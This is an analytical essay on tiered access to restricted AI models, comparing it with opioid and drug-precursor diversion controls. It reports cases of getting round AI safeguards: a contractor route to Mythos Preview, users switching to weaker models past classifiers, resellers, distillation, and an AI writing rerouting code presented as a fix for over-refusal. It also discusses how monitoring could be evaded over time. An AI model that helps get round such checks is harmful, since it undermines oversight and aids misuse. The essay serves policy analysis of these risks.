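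A company that hosts its own model can record each question and answer, compare an approved user's requests with their stated purpose, and review earlier requests if it becomes suspicious. A penetration tester's logs may show which system they attacked, and a reviewer can check whether the client gave permission. The logs also connect the activity to a verified person, which may discourage misuse. IFP similarly argues that it is a mistake to judge DNA screening only by how many bad orders it blocks.

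How far back a company can look depends on how long it keeps the data. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 data for 30 days by default, while the new US policy requires DNA suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years. A patient insider could spread a project over several months so that no 30-day period looked unusual. Longer retention would make this harder, but it would also leave more confidential research for someone to steal or misuse. Anthropic stores no logs for organisations with a retention exemption, so it has to rely more on its automated checks and the organisations' own supervision.

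Monitoring has a base-rate problem too. Of the 95,000 people approved in the first example, one is malicious. If the monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users each month, reviewers would have to check about 950 innocent people. At 15 minutes each, about as long as the human experts in the DNA study needed per customer, this would take nearly 240 hours a month.

Monitoring users over time can make it manageable to identify dangerous ones. Suppose the system flags the malicious user in half of all months, and reviewers investigate only people with at least three flags in six months. If the flags were independent, reviewers would investigate about two innocent users in each six-month period and have a 66% chance of finding the malicious one, a ratio that few entrance checks could come close to.

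In practice, flags aren't independent. A virologist whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous may be flagged every month for the same harmless reason. Reviewers could record that reason and stop investigating each repeat, as Feldman and colleagues' vaccine example suggests. But a malicious virologist could give the same explanation and avoid investigation too.

Waiting for several flags also gives a malicious user more time. In biology, a review a week later may be soon enough, because the user still has laboratory work to do. In cybersecurity, an exploit can be used immediately, so the company needs to block the most dangerous requests as they arrive, even from approved users. It should use its logs mainly to catch longer campaigns and find out who was responsible.

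Someone in Ivins's position would be especially hard to catch this way. An anthrax vaccine researcher has a good reason to ask about anthrax, so most of their requests would match their declared work even if they were planning an attack. An AI company's reviewer might not notice the one question unrelated to the vaccine. A colleague or biosafety officer who knew the project would have a better chance, but only if the company showed them the request.

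## How do restricted capabilities reach people who were never approved?

Restricted drugs and AI models usually reach unapproved people by one of four routes:

- Approved users share or sell what they have. A patient gives a spare painkiller to a relative, or an account holder lets a friend use an AI model.
- Intermediaries fail to check their customers. A wholesaler ships tablets to a pharmacy without asking why it needs so many, or a company passes requests on to a model without finding out who sent them.
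- Thieves take stock or credentials, such as a company's API keys.
- Customers lie about where they are or what they want.

One case can combine several routes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who tried to buy German scientific instruments through a Chinese distributor, claiming that the Russian customer needed them for biomedical work. The manager used Claude to find intermediaries and draft the emails, after disguising their location because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia.

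### Opioid wholesalers and pharmacies

Over two years in the 2000s, wholesalers sent nearly 9 million tablets of the opioid hydrocodone to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That was about 30 tablets a day for every resident, though many of the customers drove in from elsewhere. The pharmacy and its suppliers belonged to the closed distribution system described earlier, and the suppliers were legally required to report suspicious orders.

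Drug wholesalers rarely reported suspicious orders. McKesson, one of the three largest American wholesalers, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs at its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013. According to the Justice Department, it reported 16 of them as suspicious, all connected with a customer it had recently dropped. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar accusations. In 2017 it paid another $150 million, when its annual revenue was nearly $200 billion.

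Like the Kermit pharmacy, some clinics supplied more opioids than legitimate medical need could plausibly explain. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices worked in Florida, where "pill mills" sold opioids to patients from many other states.

The public learned the full scale of the shipments only through litigation. Thousands of cities, counties and other plaintiffs sued drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacy chains, and their lawyers obtained the DEA's ARCOS records as evidence. The Washington Post and the owner of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, went to court to make the data public. The data, which the Post published in July 2019, showed that companies had distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets between 2006 and 2012, and that six companies had handled three-quarters of them.

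The DEA had been receiving these figures all along. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency had responded slowly to the growth in opioid abuse and had used its own data poorly. Wholesalers knew less, because each saw only its own sales and a pharmacy could spread its orders among several suppliers. Since 2018, the law has required the DEA to tell wholesalers how many other suppliers a pharmacy has and how many opioids it buys in total.

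The wholesalers argued that they had filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted this in 2022, ruling that doctors' prescribing had determined how many tablets the wholesalers shipped. An appeals court revived the case in 2025. The argument has some merit, because wholesalers can't examine patients and doctors did prescribe far more opioids in those years. But it doesn't account for the shipments to Kermit, which the wholesalers could have recognised as excessive just by comparing the number of tablets with the size of the town.

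By then, most of the large companies had settled. The three biggest wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing, and CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay nearly $14 billion between them. The wholesalers had profited from the sales years before they faced costs this large, so the threat of penalties had done little to make them refuse orders.

AI companies also sell through intermediaries, including cloud platforms and firms that build products on their models. These businesses earn money from usage, as drug wholesalers do from tablet sales, and each sees only part of what a customer does. An AI company that stores its logs without analysing them would be in the same position as the DEA with its ARCOS data.

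### Friends and relatives

Diversion also happens after the last official check, in people's homes. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, Americans who misused a prescription painkiller report where they got the most recent one. In 2024, 49.9% named a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, according to Filter's *SAMHSA’s National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*. Another 43.7% named a doctor, clinic, hospital or pharmacy, and 6.4% got it some other way.

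The 49.9% includes both people who were given painkillers by a relative and people who bought them from a street dealer. An older breakdown from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey, separates these groups. In 2013 and 2014, 50.5% of people who misused painkillers had most recently got them free from a friend or relative. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because since 2015 the definition of misuse has explicitly included taking more of your own prescription than the doctor ordered. People who do this are approved users misusing their own supply, so part of the 43.7% isn't diversion.

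Among young adults surveyed between 2009 and 2014, about 69% of the opioids shared by friends or relatives came from people who had got them from only one doctor. A database that flags patients who visit several doctors would have missed these people. A stricter identity check would also have missed them, because they were who they said they were and often needed the medicine when they got it.

Official estimates of diversion probably miss most of this sharing, because people don't report giving a tablet to a relative. The DEA puts the 2026 diversion rate at 0.69% for oxycodone and 0.53% for hydrocodone, according to Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly*. Yet about 2.0 million Americans misused prescription painkillers in a single month, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, though misuse and diversion are different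 measures.

An unapproved person can borrow a colleague's approved account or ask an approved friend to run a question for them. Anthropic's lists of named users and OpenAI's physical security keys make accounts harder to lend, but they can't stop someone from pasting an exploit into a group chat.

### The Mythos Preview incident

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

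Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.

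The forum collects information about unreleased AI models, and the group reportedly acted out of curiosity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. That account comes from the group's side, and Anthropic hasn't published logs that would confirm it. If it is accurate, the incident did little direct harm, but the same access would have been just as useful to a criminal.

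Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but these people got in through a contractor that most outsiders wouldn't have considered part of the programme. They kept their access for two weeks and could reportedly still use the model when the story came out. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists asked.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He added that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His claim about China is a guess. Anthropic's September threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes no malicious use of Mythos, but it can only include what Anthropic detected.

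### Why larger programmes leak more

Simple arithmetic supports Lindner's first point. If each of the 50 organisations in a programme has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independent of the others, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one leak. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing after it expanded in June, the chance rises to 87%.

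If each of *n* organisations has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for AI access programmes.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each organisation | At least one leak among 50 | At least one leak among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
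| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |

A programme that grows from 50 members to 200 must make each member about four times less likely to leak to keep the overall risk the same. This is difficult because the first members tend to be large technology companies with big security teams, while later ones include hospitals, water companies and small nonprofits.

If 5,000 employees have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is again about 39%. This supports user limits such as Anthropic's limit of 75 people for Red Team Access, though that limit applies to each organisation, not to the whole programme.

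Real leaks aren't independent, because several organisations may use the same contractor or the same flawed software. If each organisation's risk stays the same, these shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one leak in a given year but raise the chance that a leak will affect many organisations at once. The calculation also leaves out contractors that aren't members, and the only publicly known leak from Glasswing came through such a contractor.

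The figures also weight all leaks equally, so one curious person using a model for an afternoon counts the same as a foreign intelligence service using it for a year. A company might reasonably accept an 87% chance of the curious person getting in if it can detect and end the access quickly, but no company should accept that chance of losing a copy of the model itself.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. All five involved models in the general tier, so none of them shows a restricted model reaching unapproved users. The scientists instead evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or the countries where they worked.

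The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. The platform also used a service with zero data retention, which hid what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

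In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger classifiers blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited help, most of it clerical.

In the third case, an account that looked like one customer belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated people. In about an hour, one of them got Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, switch off the body's defences. The stated goal was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers didn't block the request.

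The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, mostly with medical goals such as new painkillers. The classifiers let nearly all of this work through by design, since they target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports.

Experts disagree about how alarming this is. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, also saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

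Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and that it doesn't claim they intended harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. He points out that all the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Before drawing a conclusion, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and other evidence of a national weapons programme. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, told Gounder the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around a regional block to use the tools their American and European colleagues have.

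The disguises are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose, including vaccine research. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, because hiding a toxin's name from their readers wouldn't help anyone get past a regional block. But scientists sometimes conceal details for ordinary reasons, such as protecting unpublished results from competitors.

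Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases are among the most worrying it has found, so they are a poor guide to the typical user in a blocked country. They are good evidence that scientists there can regularly get access to Claude, but much weaker evidence that any of them is building a weapon.

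Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't tell what a user intends in such technical work, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities. The toxin cases support the claim about classifiers. Anthropic has an interest in the claim about trusted-user programmes because it runs one, but checks on institutions would at least have made it harder to use randomly named accounts like those in these cases. Such checks would have done less to stop a genuine laboratory that shared its access with a blocked one.

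### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Much of this access came through an established trade in accounts. Resellers, also known as "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to people whom an AI company won't serve. Customers don't need to deceive Anthropic themselves because the reseller has already done so. Dozens of them can use the same account, which can look to the company like one busy customer.

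Resellers also use keys stolen from real companies, which lets them benefit from those companies' good reputations. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had taken AI keys while breaking into other companies. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack more organisations. The Cyber Verification Program requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have ended this use sooner unless the thieves had also stolen the new key.

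A key stolen from a professional red team would be worth more to a thief, since it comes with permission to develop exploits.

Some people receive a restricted model's answers without knowing it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of its users was probably connected with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Neither user had tried to reach Claude, so questions about their identity or purpose could not have revealed that their requests would be sent to it.

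### Copying a model from its answers

Moonshot and DeepSeek also had another reason for collecting Claude's answers, which was distillation. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by showing it many of the teacher's answers. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can distill a company's model without permission and then offer a similar capability to people who could never have used the original.

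Anthropic says it detected distillation by seven Chinese companies between February and September 2026. It published these figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
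| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two relied more on middlemen. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data vendors, who had got them from services that passed users' requests to Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to itself. Anthropic believes MiniMax used the reseller to collect customers' conversations for training.

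These figures come from a competitor of the seven companies, and outsiders can't check them. The exchanges also vary in value. Most of Zhipu's, for example, went into cleaning up answers it had already collected.

Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs. It also says that in its own research, such a model could help someone gain dangerous biology or cyber capabilities even when the training conversations barely touched on those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions isn't enough to stop dangerous skills from spreading, because the distilled model also gains general reasoning ability from the original.

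Anthropic had so far seen no distillation attempts against the restricted-tier models Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the general-tier version, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

Limiting the number of users also slows copying. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A dishonest team of 75 approved users working at that rate would need more than six years to match Alibaba's total. But it could match Xiaomi's 400,000 in about a week, so a cap on the number of users also needs a cap on their requests or monitoring for unusual volumes.

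### What a company can take back

An AI company can cut off a user at once and trace related accounts, whereas a drug wholesaler can't stop a tablet from being used after shipping it. Tracing accounts can also reveal more than police usually learn from investigating a bottle of oxycodone. One blocked grant application, for example, led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of scientists.

Closing an account doesn't always stop the person behind it. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned with new identities. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Such groups would find it harder to return to a restricted tier, where each new account would need another passport or company registration. Users can also be hard to trace, since the only name on an account may be the reseller's.

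The company also can't take back what users have already learned or made. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief could keep asking the model new questions and the developer couldn't recall the copy, just as it can't recall an open-weight model.

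In 2023, Meta lost control of a language model without a break-in. That February, it announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied, approving each request individually. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it could not delete the model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

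## Do access tiers reduce misuse?

Refusing someone access prevents misuse only if they needed the restricted source, can't get it through diversion and can't find something else that works as well. A simple formula combines these conditions:

share of misuse prevented = *g*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)

In this formula, *g* is the share of misuse that depends on the restricted source, *d* is the share of the users who depend on it who still get it through diversion, and *s* is the share of blocked users who find an equal substitute.

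Suppose 100 people want to use AI to break into computer systems. Eighty need a restricted model and 20 can manage with ordinary tools, so *g* is 0.8. Of the 80, 16 borrow or steal an approved account, so *d* is 0.2 and the tier blocks the other 64. Half of the 64 find another model that is just as good, so *s* is 0.5. The tier therefore prevents 32 of the 100 attacks.

| *g* | *d* | *s* | Misuse prevented |
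|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8% |

In this example, halving diversion raises the share of misuse prevented from 32% to only 36%, while halving substitution raises it to 48%. A company can reduce diversion by protecting its own accounts, but it has little control over what its rivals release.

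Nobody has measured all three numbers for an AI programme, but studies of government restrictions on drugs give a rough idea of how large each can be.

### Hydrocodone's stricter schedule

In October 2014 the DEA moved painkillers such as Vicodin, which combine hydrocodone with another medicine, from Schedule III to Schedule II. Patients could no longer get refills, and doctors could no longer phone in a routine prescription.

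*Effect of US Drug Enforcement Administration's Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Analgesic Products on Opioid Analgesic Prescribing* (Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton, 2016) compared national pharmacy sales before and after the rescheduling. In the first year, pharmacies filled 22% fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combination products and dispensed 16% fewer tablets. Sales of other opioid tablets rose by only 1.2%. The large, sudden drop makes the new schedule a likely cause, but the study had no comparison group of patients unaffected by the change.

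Later studies of cancer patients found more substitution. Among older women and men with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from around 43% to 50%, according to *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*. If every new user of another opioid had switched from hydrocodone, substitution would have offset almost half of the drop, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. This estimate is rough because one patient can use both.

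Newer analyses suggest a smaller effect. Hydrocodone use among breast cancer patients was already falling before 2014, according to *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients*. The new schedule brought an immediate drop, after which use kept falling at about the old rate. The rise in other opioids was temporary, and long-term hydrocodone use did not clearly change in any patient group. Among people dying of lung cancer, researchers found no significant immediate change, only a steady decline in opioid use that they attributed to several national efforts to reduce prescribing (*Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management*). Doctors may have been less willing to change a dying patient's treatment.

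*Opioid deprescribing*, a review of stricter scheduling, also reports that hydrocodone prescribing fell and use of other opioids, particularly codeine, rose. The reviewers could not tell how the substitution happened.

All of these studies measure prescribing, and most people with cancer who take painkillers aren't misusing them. Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring misuse in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces*, which tracked drug sales on hidden websites before and after the change. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of sales by American dealers, compared with an estimated 6.7% if the schedule had stayed the same. Sales of other kinds of prescription drugs didn't jump in the same way. This suggests that some people who lost their legal supply looked for an illegal one, but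 it doesn't cancel out the fall in pharmacy sales, because the websites were a small part of the illegal market.

### Prescription databases

Prescription databases help only if doctors look at them. Some states merely offered a database, while others required doctors to check it before prescribing.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compared states that began requiring doctors to check a prescription database with states that didn't. It covered prescriptions from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. The requirement reduced the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by about 15%. Databases that doctors didn't have to check had no detectable effect.

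This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a national trend would affect both groups of states. But visiting five doctors is only a sign of misuse, and the study's data couldn't show whether patients who stopped bought pills from a dealer instead.

Even a perfect database might prevent little misuse. As described earlier, most opioids that young adults got from friends and relatives came from someone with a single doctor. If people who visit several doctors accounted for 10% of misuse, *g* in the formula would be 0.1, and the database could prevent at most 10% of misuse, even with no diversion or substitution.

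Florida's database was associated with a 25% fall in opioid overdose deaths between 2010 and 2012, according to *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida*. But Florida was also closing its pill mills in those years, and opioid supplies fell at about the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, even though those states started their databases in 2012, 2018 and 2003. The database may have helped, but a simple before-and-after comparison probably overstates its effect. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, then spread through Florida, and in 2021 it was involved in 50 times as many deaths as in 2010.

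### Methamphetamine ingredients

Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines. In 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients these laboratories used nationwide.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the results using prices, hospital and treatment records, drug tests and arrests, mainly from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. They found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

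The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within 18 months, as producers found new suppliers. In the formula, *s* was near zero just after the closures and near one 18 months later. A study of only the first three months would have made the closures look like one of the most successful drug controls on record, even though their effect would have been undetectable two years later.

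From 2004, many states made it harder to buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, for example by moving them behind the pharmacy counter. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compared states that acted at different times. They found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36%, but they found no clear change in how much of the drug people used. Small home laboratories supplied only part of the market, and large producers, many of them in Mexico, could make up the difference.

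The laws may still have been worthwhile, since a home laboratory can burn down a house or poison the children living in it. But they would have looked much more effective judged by the number of laboratories than by the number of drug users. Similarly, the number of accounts an AI company reports closing doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

### A pill that was harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, its long-acting oxycodone tablet, with a version that was much harder to crush, snort or inject. Approved patients could still get the drug, so the change was to the product rather than to the access tier. But it almost overnight removed a form of the drug that people were misusing, which let researchers measure what those people turned to next.

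Cicero and colleagues asked people entering treatment for opioid dependence what they had been using. After OxyContin was redesigned, fewer named it and more named heroin. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* treated this result as a warning about future controls. In a smaller group that had misused both versions, 24% had found a way around the new design and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Those figures resemble the *d* and *s* in the formula, though people entering treatment were probably more dependent than the average user and so more likely to look for a substitute.

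Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated. Misuse fell more in the high-misuse states, but heroin deaths also rose more. They estimated that the reformulated pill could account for up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths in the following years. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and climbed fastest where heroin had already been easy to get. By their estimate, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

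Other researchers have questioned how much of this the new OxyContin explains. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* points out that heroin was becoming cheaper, purer and easier to find in the same years, and that fentanyl arrived after 2013. In West Virginia, falling shipments of prescription opioids may have done more than the new OxyContin to shift deaths towards illegal drugs, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*. The state had received far more hydrocodone than OxyContin, so a change to one brand may have mattered less there.

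The West Virginia result weakens the case against the pill but adds to the evidence that people substitute one drug for another. If cutting legal shipments sent people to heroin, then restricting who gets a drug can have the same side effect as redesigning it.

The reformulated pill reduced some harms. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, poison-centre reports, overdose deaths and recent use all fell for the drug, but whether total harm fell is heavily disputed. In Canada, most opioid deaths didn't involve crushing or injecting tablets, so a pill that was harder to crush could not have prevented them.

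The formula counts every case of misuse equally, which is a mistake if the substitute does more harm than the original. Let *h* be the average harm from a substituted case, divided by the harm from the case it replaces. The share of harm prevented is then *g*(1 − *d*)(1 − *sh*).

Injecting heroin is about three times as likely to cause an overdose as injecting prescription opioids, according to *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain*. If *h* is 3 and the other numbers stay at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is −32%, meaning that the restriction increases total harm by about a third even though it reduces the number of people misusing drugs by the same proportion. It reduces total harm only if *s* is below one third. Not everyone injects, so this exaggerates the risk for the average user, but it is consistent with what Evans and colleagues found.

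An attacker who loses access to a restricted AI model will usually switch to a weaker one, so *h* should normally be below 1. But if the attacker switches to an open-weight model, the company can no longer notice the attack or warn the target.

### Why nobody can judge pathogen controls by counting attacks

Researchers could study drug controls because thousands of people overdose every year. Deadly attacks with pathogens are so rare that researchers can learn almost nothing from counting them about whether pathogen controls work.

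Suppose that, without better controls, the United States would suffer one serious attack every 25 years on average. It would still have a 37% chance of going 25 years without one. If new controls halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%. So 25 years without an attack are fairly likely whether or not the controls work. It would take about 75 years without an attack to rule out the old rate by the usual 5% standard, and by then the technology, the laws and the potential attackers would all have changed.

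One attack wouldn't prove that the controls had failed, either. They might have cut the rate from one attack every 25 years to one every 100, and that one might have happened early. Deaths are an even worse measure than attacks, because a single epidemic could kill more people than all previous attacks combined.

Inspectors can instead test individual steps by counting lost samples, checking how quickly a laboratory notices an intruder, or placing fake orders with DNA suppliers, as the MIT researchers did. These tests measure *d* fairly directly, but they don't show how many people would try to cause an epidemic, or how many of those people have another route.

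If no one uses AI to start an epidemic in the next ten years, Anthropic and OpenAI won't be able to show that restricting access to their biology models was the reason. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers could in principle measure the effect of restricting access to cyber capabilities much sooner.

### What attackers can already get

AI companies claim that access tiers have two benefits. One is denial, or keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. The other is a head start, which gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers catch up.

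How much misuse is prevented by denying people access to a model depends heavily on whether it can do things that other models can't. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier thinks people have exaggerated that difference. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and rejects the common belief that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models do.

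Fortune (2026) reported that the security company AISLE gave small models sections of code containing flaws that Mythos had found, and the models found the same flaws. AISLE made the task easier by choosing which sections to show them, and Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security company, replied that the hard part was finding the flaws without that help. Other experts suggested that an attacker could cut a large program into pieces and give each one to a small model. This might work, but the attacker would probably have to sort through many false alarms.

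Independent tests suggest that models differ in their ability to carry out whole attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Schneier's claim is therefore more plausible for recognising a flaw in a given piece of code than for planning and completing an attack.

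Any such difference shrinks over time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from a policy institute that wants urgent government action, notes that models already had sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. Anthropic expected many companies to soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. It believes Chinese rivals are six to 12 months behind, according to a CNBC report cited in *Why Anthropic is right to sound the alarm on AI cyber risk*, an opinion article. That is a competitor's estimate, and the gap may not be the same for finding flaws as for exploiting them.

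Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears after nine months, raising *s* from 0.2 to 1, while *g* and *d* stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The tier prevents 51% of misuse for the first nine months and none after that. Over 18 months it prevents about 26%, or less if some attackers wait for the open-weight model.

For some AI biology tools, the lag may not matter. Most of the tools with high misuse potential in the study described earlier were already fully open source, so a restricted tier at one company would prevent very little misuse of them.

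### Stamos's objection

The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos made the argument about substitutes in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline because of a government directive. Stamos teaches at Stanford, is chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor and used to be Facebook's chief security officer. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

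If Stamos is right, *s* was close to one for Fable 5, and taking it offline prevented almost no misuse. But his finding is about the general-tier version, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, would have been equally harmless if everyone had access to it. The finding could support tiers, since it suggests that the general version was safe enough to sell.

Supporters of tiers can also answer that delay has value even when substitutes are certain to arrive. Anthropic's case for Glasswing depends on this argument. Stamos's objection is then much weaker against restricting a model that is ahead, provided that defenders use the delay.

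### What companies publish about prevented misuse

AI companies publish tests of their safeguards and descriptions of users they have caught. Neither shows how much misuse a tier prevents.

In October 2026 Anthropic tested the tiers of its Cyber Verification Program on 50 attempts at multi-stage attack tasks, using Opus 5.5. For a customer outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. For a customer with Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50. They blocked none for Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

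The tiers separate users as Anthropic intended, at least on this test. Much depends on vetting, because someone wrongly admitted to Red Team Access faces almost no further obstacle on tasks like these. The test doesn't measure what a blocked attacker does next.

Anthropic's September threat report describes no malicious use of Mythos. Apart from one attempt at distillation, the cases involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions on Mythos may have worked, or these attackers may not have needed Mythos, in which case *g* was low for them. The report doesn't show which, since attacks prevented by a lack of access to Mythos wouldn't appear in it. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable cases, which aren't typical of misuse.

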